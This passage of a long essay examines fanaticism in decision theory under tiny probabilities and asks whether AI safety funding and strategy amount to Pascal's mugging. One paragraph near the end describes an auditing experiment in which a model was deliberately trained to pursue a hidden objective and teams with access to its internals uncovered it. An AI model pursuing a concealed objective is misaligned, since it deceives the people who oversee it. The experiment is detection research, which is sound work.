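1. A large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a tiny decrease in its probability. Each ticket is therefore better than the one before.
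2. Betterness is transitive, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The last ticket is therefore better than the first.
3. The devil can continue until the probability is as close to zero as he likes. Some tiny chance of an enormous payoff is therefore better than any certain good.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it leads to the third step, which is almost the same as being fanatical in Wilkinson's sense. To avoid recklessness, a theory must deny either the first step, which is timidity, or transitivity.

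A person with bounded utility is timid. If *k* is 1,000 years, the ticket after four swaps has a utility of 0.9960 and the ticket after five has a utility of 0.9950, so they stop at 10,000 years. They would also refuse to trade that ticket for a 99.5% chance of any number of years, however large. Someone with a one-in-a-million probability floor is timid too, but they accept 13,808 swaps before refusing one, and by then their chance of surviving the night is about one in a million.

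The introduction to utilitarianism in *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that the dying person could have stopped at a better than 99% chance of ten billion years. Almost anyone would rather stop there than continue to the end, but whoever stops has to explain why the next swap is bad when it looks as good as the last ten.

Someone who denies transitivity can accept every swap and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But if they would pay a little for each improvement, they would also pay to return to the first ticket, and the devil could start again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, though they think their argument could reasonably lead someone to take it more seriously.

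### The case for accepting fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to argue against timidity. Suppose there is a 10% chance of drawing a golden ticket, which sets off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to adjust the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 the other 1%. A second adjustment raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand adjustments, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives 99% of the time and none otherwise.

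If someone refuses to exchange the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 people for a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number, they must reject one of the thousand adjustments. That means giving up a 99% chance of saving ten times as many people to avoid a 1% chance of saving one person fewer, which is much harder to defend than refusing one of the devil's tickets.

A planner who puts a ceiling on the total value of the world can also end up favoring long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was horrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, and even a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the conspiracy theory is true, a benefit to a few people adds much more. The planner may therefore choose to help a few people only if the very unlikely theory is true, rather than help everyone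 if it is false.

Kosonen shows that combining bounded utility with a view on which lives add up can lead to choices that are better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose a million people are in danger. Under one plan, a coin toss decides whether they all live or all die. Under the other, exactly 490,000 of them survive, chosen at random. Each person has a 50% chance of surviving under the first plan and a 49% chance under the second. With *k* at 100,000 lives, the first plan has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.99, so a bounded planner chooses the plan that is worse for every individual. Many people would make the same choice to avoid the risk of all million dying, so this is probably a smaller objection than the raffle.

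Wilkinson argues that our dislike of fanaticism is poor evidence against it because people handle small probabilities badly. In studies he cites, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk, and some would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings show that people neglect risks they should take seriously, but they are weaker evidence about chances like one in 10^100, where neglecting the risk may not be a mistake.

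Monton objects that we live only once, so a person who keeps taking long shots will probably die before one succeeds. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, and if all of them maximize expected value, some of the long shots will succeed. This reply works when the gambles are independent, but grants for the foundation's vast-future project are not independent.

### Events in distant places

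Defenders of fanaticism also argue that anyone who rejects it must let events they can't affect determine what they ought to do. Suppose a planner with *k* at one million lives must choose between two rescues. Rescue X has a 1% chance of saving 10 billion people. Rescue Y has a 1-in-100,000 chance, in a different set of circumstances, of saving 10 million. X is a thousand times as likely to work and would save a thousand times as many people, so she chooses X.

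She then learns that 10 million people in a distant galaxy will survive in exactly the circumstances in which X would succeed. Nothing she does can affect them.

| Option | 1% case | 1-in-100,000 case | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 10 billion saved | None | 0.0100 |
| Y alone | None | 10 million saved | 0.00001 |
| X and the distant survivors | 10.01 billion | None | 0.010000 |
| Y and the distant survivors | 10 million | 10 million | 0.010010 |

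If she counts the distant survivors, Y is now slightly better. In the 1% case, the 10 million people in the galaxy already bring her utility so close to its ceiling that another 10 billion add almost nothing. According to Tomi Francis's *Summary* of the paper, the two situations differ only in whether somebody in that galaxy decided to attempt a rescue. The coincidence between the galaxy and rescue X is contrived, but it's hard to see why it should matter at all.

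Even without a coincidence, how most bounded scales rank two options depends on what has already happened elsewhere. If utility is the arctangent of total value *v*, which also has a ceiling, one unit of value for certain can be compared with a 40% chance of an unlimited amount. If nothing else of value exists, the certain unit has the higher expected utility, 0.79 against 0.63. If three units already exist far away, the gamble does, 1.38 against 1.33. Wilkinson answered "So much the worse for that utility function" when a reader raised an arctangent scale in the discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*.

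The exponential formula avoids this problem. Adding a known amount of value elsewhere multiplies every e^(−*v*/*k*) by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But the formula avoids the problem only because it has no lower limit, so a planner who uses it is still vulnerable to a mugger who makes threats.

Wilkinson's last argument concerns uncertainty about the distant past. Historians know little about how many people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, or how well they lived. He argues that someone who rejects fanaticism, and who also refuses to let known events in the distant past change their choice, will be in a strange position. While the facts about the Indus Valley are uncertain, they should prefer a particular risky option to a safe one. Yet they can already tell that they would no longer prefer it once they learned the facts, whatever archaeologists discovered.

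### Russell's reply

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) accepts that these results are strange but finds that the general principles behind them also count against fanaticism. The galaxy argument rests on Separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two options never changes which is better. Russell tests this principle with three lotteries whose prizes are happy lives.

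In lottery W, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 lives if this takes one toss, and it doubles with each further toss. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds, but each of their prizes is one life smaller, so W is better than either. By Separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there.

Russell then uses one extra coin to decide how the prizes in X and Y line up. The table gives the prizes when the first heads in the main sequence comes on toss 1, 2 or 3.

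| Lottery | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 |
| X | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 7, 15 |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 | 1, 1, 1 |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |
| W twice | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |

X and Y each still have a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7. But together they now always produce exactly as many lives as two plays of W, so the pair can't be worse than those two plays. Anyone who cares only about the number of lives must therefore give up Separability or deny that W is better than X, and Russell thinks W's advantage is very hard to deny.

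A defender of fanaticism can limit Separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is consistent and still supports the galaxy argument. Russell asks what would justify the limit, since the reason for the principle, that unaffected events are irrelevant, applies to every gamble. He makes a similar objection to the Indus Valley argument. It relies on the principle that an option can't be better now if, whatever you learned, it would not be better, and that principle rules out fanaticism.

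He also describes two kinds of bounded scale. A planner can add separate bounded scales for nearby and distant events, so that distant events never change a nearby choice. But once a distant galaxy is near its ceiling, no number of extra happy lives there could make up for a large loss here, although the same lives would count for much more elsewhere. Or the planner can apply one ceiling to the total, which treats all places alike but lets distant events affect nearby choices. A foundation that caps only the stakes of its own projects is doing something like using separate scales.

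Russell concludes that every consistent view is very strange and that it's too early to be confident in any of them. This seems fair. The distant galaxy is still an awkward case for anyone who accepts bounded utility, but it no longer gives a planner much reason to accept fanaticism.

### Sums that never settle

A more basic problem with unbounded value is that expected values may not exist. Suppose a grant has a 1/2 chance of doing 2 units of good, a 1/4 chance of doing 4 units of harm, a 1/8 chance of doing 8 units of good, and so on. Multiplying each probability by its payoff gives +1, −1, +1, −1, without end. The running total alternates between 1 and 0, so the grant has no expected value and the planner can't compare it with anything.

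An expected utility summed over every possible hypothesis can fail to converge for the same reason as in the coin games. If utility always lies between −1 and 1, no term can exceed its hypothesis's probability in absolute value, and the sum converges because the probabilities add up to 1. Yudkowsky's combined leverage and complexity penalties instead make the total finite by lowering the probabilities.

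When every payoff is good, the expected value can be infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game, and a trader can then exploit the player. Suppose the game pays in happy years and you value them without limit. You play and win 16 years. A new ticket has infinite expected value, so you would give back the 16 years and pay a fee for one. You win 4 years with it and trade again. Whatever you win, you would rather have another ticket, so the trader can keep collecting fees without ever paying a prize.

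Beckstead and Thomas show that this doesn't depend on expected utility theory. A similar game can be built from finite prizes, and anyone who is reckless would value its ticket above every prize they could win. No real trader could honour such a game, so a foundation needn't worry about being offered one. The missing sums are a more practical worry, because they leave a planner without an answer even when nobody is trying to cheat them.

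A reckless person also has to care about infinite payoffs. If any certain finite good is worse than a tiny chance of some large enough finite reward, it must also be worse than the same chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilization that is almost sure infinite value is impossible. It can build a wonderful but finite utopia or spend its resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value. Reckless people would keep looking until they were certain of failure, which might never happen. For now, helping humanity survive and flourish may serve both the finite and the infinite goal, so caring about infinite value might change our reasons more than our actions.

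*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) compares infinite expectations using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. The St. Petersburg game gets one of the smaller infinite values. The method helps to rank infinite options, but anyone who adopts it still prefers any finite chance of an infinite good, however small, to any guaranteed finite good.

### Hedging between the two views

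A planner who finds both sides troubling might give some weight to each, but even a small weight on unbounded value can determine the choice. Suppose the foundation gives 99% weight to its ceiling and 1% to the view that the stakes have no limit, and an ordinary stake counts about the same under both. The vast future then has a value of 1% of 1,000, or 10, slightly more than the obscure design's 9.5. If the applicants multiply their claimed stake by a thousand, the vast future's value rises to 10,000.

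Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this. If a person treats uncertainty about value like any other uncertainty, maximizes expected utility, and prefers any option that is better according to every theory they take seriously, then their utility must be a weighted sum of the utilities in those theories. If utility is unbounded above in one of the theories, it is unbounded above in the sum. The planner can avoid this by acting only on the theory they find most plausible, but this means ignoring the others. For a foundation, that is probably better than choosing grants based on a view it almost entirely rejects.

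Recent work has moved towards intermediate positions. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends a moderate view against the new arguments for fanaticism. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes, from fairly fanatical to fairly anti-fanatical, and rules out only the most sweeping versions of each. If Tarsney is right, a foundation that adopts a ceiling and one that does not may both be reasonable, even though they disagree about long odds.

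### Doing without a formal rule

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes a fourth option beyond Beckstead and Thomas's three: stop treating formal decision theory as the test of rationality. He compares it to quantum mechanics and general relativity, which physicists use with great success without applying both to every problem. Many decision theorists already accept that their methods fail for the St. Petersburg game. He thinks people may reasonably disregard the theory's recommendations when probabilities fall below some vague threshold, and he declines to say exactly where it is.

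Richard Chappell objected in the comments that giving up formulas doesn't avoid the problem. However you would actually respond to each of the devil's offers, he argued, your choices will be reckless, timid or intransitive. If no pattern of choices is reasonable, the problem is with the idea of a reasonable choice, not with the mathematics. Schwitzgebel replied that he doesn't have to commit in advance. If he met the devil, the experience would upset so many of his beliefs that he can't say now what would be reasonable then.

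Chappell is right that every set of choices has one of the three faults, but Schwitzgebel is right that a person doesn't need a complete policy for offers nobody will ever make. Schwitzgebel's reply is less useful to a funder, because applicants need to know the rules before they apply, and a funder who decides case by case can easily find one long shot reasonable and dismiss another because of who proposed it. The foundation could follow Schwitzgebel and set aside the vast future, whose one-in-a-trillion probability nobody can estimate with confidence. It could not treat the obscure design the same way, because people routinely plan for 1-in-10,000 risks.

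## Whether AI safety strategy has become fanatical

Critics have compared work on AI risk to Pascal's mugging for more than a decade. Some are criticizing the whole field, others planners who focus on the next few years, and others people who keep working although they expect humanity to lose. Each case depends on a different doubtful probability, so the comparison may be fair for only some of them.

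### The argument from 10^52 lives

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews spent a weekend at Google with effective altruists and came away worried. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints part of his Vox article. People there commonly told him that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk would do more good than fighting poverty. They reasoned that an infinitesimal rise in the odds that 10^52 future people will exist saves far more lives. Matthews objected that the same logic could defend almost anything, such as giving $10 to a wizard who asks for it.

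The number comes from Nick Bostrom, who also wrote the dialogue about the mugger. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) starts with a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which allows about 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 10^8 lives. If future minds run on computers and spread through space, he puts the potential at 10^52 lives or more. Even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he says, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^20 lives.

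Bostrom's calculation contains an error. *Help me understand this expected value calculation* uses his own inputs and gets 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30, ten billion times his answer. Correcting the error doesn't change his conclusion, which is a bad sign, because an argument that reaches the same conclusion despite a ten-billionfold error will support nearly any project.

Bostrom estimates the value of a given reduction in risk without claiming that anybody can achieve it. But he adds that one might argue even the tiniest reduction is worth more than saving a billion people for certain. A donor who acted on this would let a billion people die for a 10^−20 chance of saving the future, which is very close to fanaticism in Wilkinson's sense. Bostrom himself recommends something milder, maximizing the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and calls it a rule of thumb.

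The size of the stake is open to dispute too. Suppose that humanity runs the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, that this century is worth *v*, the next 2*v*, the one after that 3*v*, and so on. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth *f* × *v* / *r*. At a risk of 20% per century, removing all of this century's risk is worth only five times as much as the century itself, because a later disaster will probably cause extinction anyway. To reach astronomical numbers, one has to believe that the danger is temporary. Bostrom believes it is, because once humanity has self-sustaining colonies in space, no disaster on a single planet can kill everyone, and a mature civilization will have fewer dangerous inventions left to make. These are reasonable guesses, but the 10^52 figure depends on them.

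Matthews also had no faith that anyone could tell whether a donation cuts the odds of catastrophe by 10^−17 or by only 10^−65, a complaint Scott Alexander (2015) quotes in *Stop Adding Zeroes*. With 10^52 lives at stake, the first would save 10^35 lives in expectation and the second a ten-trillionth of one.

Alexander's title hints at the answer, which is to estimate the chance that a donation will matter as one would for any other project. The 10^52 figure then makes little difference. Giving a donation a 10^−65 chance of mattering means being almost as sure that it will fail as that a shuffled pack of cards won't come out in an order named beforehand. A forum reply, *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, likewise denies that uncertainty is a reason for tiny odds. But uncertainty doesn't support 10^−17 either.

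### Who relies on it

Some people did make the argument Matthews criticized. Karnofsky (2016) recalls that most of the MIRI supporters he met used to argue that the goal was so important that "even an infinitesimal chance of success" would make MIRI the best charity. For some time, he thought this was his main disagreement with them.

Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had already rejected the argument, writing that he would "abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. He argued that the world faces several equally large dangers, so if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate, some other project should have a larger chance of an equally large effect. This reasoning is right for a planner choosing among projects with the same stakes, but it doesn't help a donor choosing between the best AI project and malaria nets, where the stakes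 differ enormously.

Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, asked critics to drop the comparison because it ignored what people in the field believe. He wrote that most of them think they have a low but real chance of affecting the outcome, like a voter in an election or one more researcher looking for a malaria cure. He had made the election comparison at length in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (Wiblin, 2012).

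Voting is a good comparison for the arithmetic, but the evidence is weaker for AI safety. A voter knows that votes decide elections and can estimate the margin from polls. Nobody has a record of averted AI catastrophes with which to estimate how many researchers it takes to avert one.

Readers of the 2015 post pointed out that people had raised Pascal's mugging in response to arguments like Bostrom's, and one reader heard that kind of argument more than any other. A defender replied by betting that Bostrom himself would give a collective effort better than a 1% chance of success. On this account, the tiny numbers are a fallback for answering someone who thinks the work will almost certainly fail, and advocates would do better to argue that the problem can probably be solved. That is good advice, because listeners have less reason to trust an advocate's claim that the chance is large once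 the advocate has said that any chance would be enough.

Other critics doubt the danger itself. Evans (2015), in *The Great AI Swindle*, calls worry about unfriendly AI a folly that afflicts only the very intelligent, and thinks humanity faces many likelier risks this century.

### Probabilities with no method behind them

In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. Nobody said one in a sextillion and then appealed to the septillions of people who might live later. Brennan's own figure is about 1%, roughly the chance that someone has red hair, and people reason about chances like that all the time. Engineers working on electric aircraft or malaria vaccines would give a tiny figure if asked the same question.

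These are all baseline risks. A reader who works in the field pointed out in a comment on Brennan's essay that a typical person's influence on them may still be vanishingly small.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, question the baseline probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic using similar past events, a reliable theory, or personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no theory like the physics that lets astronomers extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predicting events) put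 it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

We can't tell from a good record whom to believe either, because a forecaster could exaggerate every rare danger and never be caught. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. The first is better, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing this reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

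They then warn against Pascal's wager. If extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents all future lives, preventing it must be everybody's top priority all the time. And even without future lives, a 1% risk to billions of people would seem to justify drastic steps, such as stopping AI development. They think governments should instead choose policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible.

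A 1% risk isn't tiny, so this objection is about the evidence for the probability rather than its size. It is strongest against governments that want to restrict what other people do, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A foundation spending its own money could therefore agree with most of their essay and still fund AI safety.

One of their readers noticed that the uncertainty also applies to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they know that. Another reader raised a problem that affects leverage estimates more directly. Estimating what safety work achieves requires estimating what would happen without it. Companies try to make their products controllable anyway, and nobody can say how much safety work would happen regardless.

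### Malaria nets and a chain of 10 per cents

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who edits AI safety research for a living, gives a tenth of his income to a charity that distributes malaria nets. He explains why with a chain of assumptions:

- AI has a 6% chance of destroying humanity.
- Some intervention would reduce that risk by a tenth of its size.
- People have a 10% chance of identifying it.
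- Having identified it, they have a 10% chance of carrying it out.

Multiplying these gives a 6 in 100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, which would save an expected 480,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. Bed nets save a life for about $4,000, so AI safety would be more cost-effective if it could achieve this for less than $1.92 billion.

He thinks the last two figures are far too high because engineers seldom get something right the first time, companies have huge incentives to press on, and a solution would need support from governments that agree on very little. He says that optimism is useful to people working on a hard problem, but that donors should correct for it.

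Some of these obstacles are lower than he suggests. A reader pointed out that avoiding the worst accidents doesn't require an AI that follows its instructions exactly, and that a small group of governments might be enough. Many countries could have built nuclear weapons or edited human embryos on a large scale, and most have refrained.

Another reader objected to the structure of the estimate. At the time, he understood the second step to be a 1% cut in the risk, so the chain gave a 1-in-10,000 chance of solving the problem if it existed. On that reading, the writer was 94% sure that humanity would be fine without help and almost certain that, if it wasn't, help would be useless. The reader asked why there couldn't be a danger that a thousand researchers could remove in ten years. He thought that splitting a claim into steps and giving each a reasonable-sounding probability can produce almost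 any answer, and he put the chance of preventing a catastrophe nearer to 1 in 10.

They disagree by a factor of about 1,000 over a single number, and whose estimate is closer is a matter of judgement. They largely agree on the principle. The reader said that if he thought the chance was below 1 in 10,000, and that humanity would die out in a few centuries anyway, he would abandon the expected-value calculation because it would feel like Pascal's mugging.

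The nets also provide a benchmark that doesn't depend on the chain. Spending $1 billion on nets saves 250,000 people, or about 3 in 100,000 of the world's population. If a donor counts only people now alive, AI safety work has to lower the risk of extinction by about 3 in 100,000 per $1 billion to do as well. The estimate that Kosonen borrowed from Greaves and MacAskill, 1 in 100,000 for the same sum, is about a third of that. Placing a modest value on future generations would make up the difference, without relying on 10^52 lives.

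If AI kills everyone in a few years, children protected by bed nets also lose most of the benefit. This possibility lowers the value of nets by at most 6% on the writer's figures, but by half for someone who thinks the risk is 50%.

### What one career might change

Published estimates of what a person or a sum of money achieves are scarce, and they use different units. The table converts five of them to a common unit by assuming that a ten-year research career costs $2 million and that returns don't diminish.

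| Where the figure comes from | Original form | Chance that one career averts catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Salamon's early estimate | 8 lives per dollar | 1 in 500 |
| The reply to the net donor | A 1-in-10 chance that 1,000 researchers remove a 6% risk in ten years | 1 in 170,000 |
| Level needed to match nets, counting only people now alive | 3 in 100,000 per $1 billion | 1 in 16 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 100,000 per $1 billion | 1 in 50 million |
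| Greenblatt's lower limit for one leading researcher | 1 in 10 billion per lifetime | 1 in 10 billion |

The second row combines two of that reader's remarks, which he might not have combined himself. Greenblatt meant that a value far below the figure in the last row would be surprising. Salamon's estimate can hold only for small sums, because at 8 lives per dollar the first $1 billion would save everyone on Earth. None of the five figures is based on measurement.

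Only the first two rows are above one in a million, the threshold Lewis proposed in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. The chance that one career in AI safety makes a difference may therefore look Pascalian, as it does for a single vote in a big election, so it is better to test the effort as a whole. The chance for the whole effort is 0.6% in the second row, 6 in 100,000 in the malaria-net donor's chain, and 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion in Greaves and MacAskill's figure. All three are at least ten times Lewis's threshold.

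A sceptic can get below that threshold by making two pessimistic assumptions. With the superforecasters' 0.38% in place of 6%, the net donor's chain still gives 3.8 in a million. If the best intervention also cuts the risk by only 1% of its size instead of 10%, the result is 0.38 in a million. Both assumptions are defensible, but most critics who call the whole field a Pascal's mugging have argued only for the first.

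None of these estimates subtracts the chance that the field makes matters worse.

### Whether the work has changed anything

The years since 2015 provide some evidence. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says it is now extremely obvious that he was wrong. That weekend he had met Chris Olah, who went on to more or less found the study of the inner workings of AI models and to co-found Anthropic. He also met Amanda Askell, who is now responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the research group Redwood Research. Matthews had assumed that if AI mattered so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now trusts those institutions less and the people he met much more.

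Matthews says he was wrong to dismiss the idea that AI might soon be hugely important, but not that he should have accepted anybody's exact view of the danger. His change of mind also doesn't justify the argument from 10^52 lives. It shows that the people he had disagreed with were better than he was at judging how likely the scenario was, but not whether they had any leverage in it.

His readers argued about whether the field had made much difference. One sceptic accepted that it had been right about AI progress but doubted that it had altered much, because companies want reliable products and would have studied their models anyway, and films had made people worry about rebellious machines decades earlier. Defenders pointed to government AI safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, training programmes and public advocacy, all of which drew on people from the movement who accepted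 less money or prestige to do the work. Another reader noted that these are intermediate steps. They show that people took positions from which they could reduce the risk, but not that the risk had fallen, which was the sceptic's question.

An experiment from the same discussion has the same limitation. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three had access to the model's internals and training data and succeeded, while the fourth could only send it questions and failed. Techniques for looking inside a model can therefore help find a fault that was planted deliberately. The sceptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a dish, which is a little harsh, because a method that failed this test would have been worth abandoning.

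Another reader thought critics should instead argue that early work on AI safety may have started the race between companies sooner and made it more intense. People worried about AI helped introduce DeepMind's founders to one another and supported the creation of OpenAI. If this did accelerate the race, the field clearly had leverage, and some of the effects were harmful.

The most useful part of this history for a donor's estimate is that Olah and Askell gained their influence inside a company. There is now quite good evidence that someone can affect what a leading company does by joining it. The evidence is much weaker for a small grant to an outside team whose tool a company might adopt, which was the 10% row in the foundation's chain.

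### Concentrating on early AI

Greenblatt gives AI about a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Partly for this reason, he thinks most people should focus on short timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term and 13% for the one after. That leaves 24% for dates after January 2037. The two men are forecasting different thresholds, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but neither considers early AI very unlikely.

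Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland are much less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, runs from 2027 to 2195. Lifland's runs from 2028 to 2165.

A person who thinks early AI has a 2% chance will see Greenblatt's advice as a bet on an unlikely event. The table shows what the break-even rule implies for several probabilities. The last column is the share of effort early AI gets if its leverage is three times the average elsewhere.

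| Probability of early AI | Multiplier needed for half of the effort | Share at a multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2.6 | 54% |
| 25% | 3 | 50% |
| 10% | 9 | 25% |
| 2% | 49 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.3% |

With a multiplier of 3, leverage weighting is fairly harmless whoever is right about the dates. A sceptic who adopted Greenblatt's method with a probability of 2% would put 6% of the effort into early AI and could complain that Greenblatt devotes far too much to it, but that would be an ordinary disagreement about a forecast. As Lewis says of people who estimate a risk at 1 in 1,000 and call themselves victims of Pascal's wager, a lower probability makes the work proportionally less promising but doesn't justify dismissing it out of hand.

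The charge of fanaticism would have more force against a planner who raised the leverage multiplier whenever the probability fell. One test is to ask planners what share of their effort they would give to early AI if they thought it had a 2% chance. A planner who answers "about 6%" is still taking the probability into account. A planner who still answers "half" needs to justify a multiplier of 49, and the usual reasons were meant to support a multiplier of about 3.

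*AI 2027* used a date that was reasonable but can look suspicious from outside. It describes AI overtaking humans in 2027, but when it came out Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started and that redating a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. He thought any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles was acceptable if the authors were open about it. A reader worried that the public would dismiss the whole subject once 2027 passed. Both have a point, but a scenario that close to the middle of its authors' forecasts isn't Pascalian.

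Even people with short timelines have reasons to keep some long projects. Toby Ord gives the example of writing a book that, on his timelines, has a 1-in-5 chance of appearing too late, and so keeps 80% of its expected value. He thinks the professionals working on AI risk already hedge strongly against early AI, and so may be neglecting slow work such as founding organizations. One of his readers replied that they hedge badly, because research on problems other than alignment usually assumes there will be time to use the results. The reader had seen almost no reports explaining how anyone would solve those problems if there were not. If the reader is right, the field could be paying too little attention to early AI in areas where a critic might expect fanaticism.

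### Working in a world that looks lost

The hardest cases involve people who expect to fail. In 2024, Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone, argued online about whether anybody might rescue us. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches. If humanity survives in some of them, the survivors might offer the AI in our branch resources in exchange for sparing us. Soares replied that survivors who were recognizably us would probably occupy less than 2^−75 of the total, or 1 in 38 sextillion. He chose that figure because survivors rarer than this couldn't trade for even one star on our behalf, even if they controlled every star within reach.

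Two people arguing against Soares, one of them Greenblatt, asked why he worked on AI safety at all. The other supposed that each year there is at least a 0.1% chance that somebody as important as Soares dies, becomes seriously ill or loses a career to scandal. Quantum events eventually affect ordinary ones, such as who falls ill and which children are born, so luck changes how much good work gets done. If luck could shift humanity's chance of survival by only about 2^−75 in total, the work can't matter much more. He calculated that a year of Soares's work would lower the risk by at most 2^−62, about 1 in 5 quintillion.

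The most Pascalian remark in the exchange came from the opponent questioning Soares, who then said that 2^−62 might still be worth it because the stakes are astronomical, and that Soares should switch to malaria only if the exponent were more like −100.

Soares answered that his opponents had confused two kinds of probability. Whether humanity survives may already be physically determined, in the sense that few quantum accidents would change the outcome, but he doesn't know what that outcome is. He is unsure how people will respond to argument and how sensibly governments will act if the public changes its mind. Someone in a deterministic universe would still have reason to act on that kind of uncertainty.

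Suppose a planner thinks there is a 95% chance that humanity is beyond help and a 5% chance that argument can still influence the outcome. In the second case, her project would raise the probability of survival by 1 in 10,000. Her chance of making a difference is 0.05 × 0.0001, or 5 in a million. That chance is the same whether the quantum probability of survival in the hopeless worlds is 2^−75 or 2^−1,000.

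Greenblatt argued that if Soares's whole career lowers the risk by at least 1 in 10 billion, and a quantum accident before his birth could have prevented his existence, then that single accident changed the chance of survival by far more than 2^−75. By the same reasoning, an illness that costs Soares one week of work changes it by about 1 in 10 trillion. Soares agreed that accidents 50 years ago could easily have made the difference to survival. He was less sure about accidents from today onward, but said the question didn't affect his choice of work, because he had never meant 2^−75 as the chance that his work would succeed.

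He is right about that, so the exchange doesn't show that he is fanatical. He also said that the worlds that respond to his choices are the ones that give those choices meaning. Considering only those worlds is a sound way to choose among AI projects, since the projects all depend on the same worlds. It isn't enough for choosing between AI and malaria nets, because nets also save children in the hopeless worlds, at least for as long as those worlds last. For that comparison he needs the equivalent of the planner's 5%, which he didn't give in the exchange.

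Another writer who shares much of MIRI's outlook did say roughly where he would stop. He said hard work would obviously not be worth doing if it raised humanity's chance of survival fivefold, but only from 1 in 10^(10^100). He called odds of 1 in 100 very dire but far too high to justify giving up and watching television until the end. The 1 in 100 figure was a made-up example, and the two figures are many orders of magnitude apart.

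On the logistic curve, if survival has a 1-in-100 chance, a research programme that improves the odds by 1% raises that chance by about 1 in 10,000, well above Lewis's line. If survival has a one-in-a-million chance, the same programme adds 1 in 100 million. Even a programme that doubled the odds would add only one in a million, and that would be the combined effect of everyone involved, not one person's share of a larger effort.
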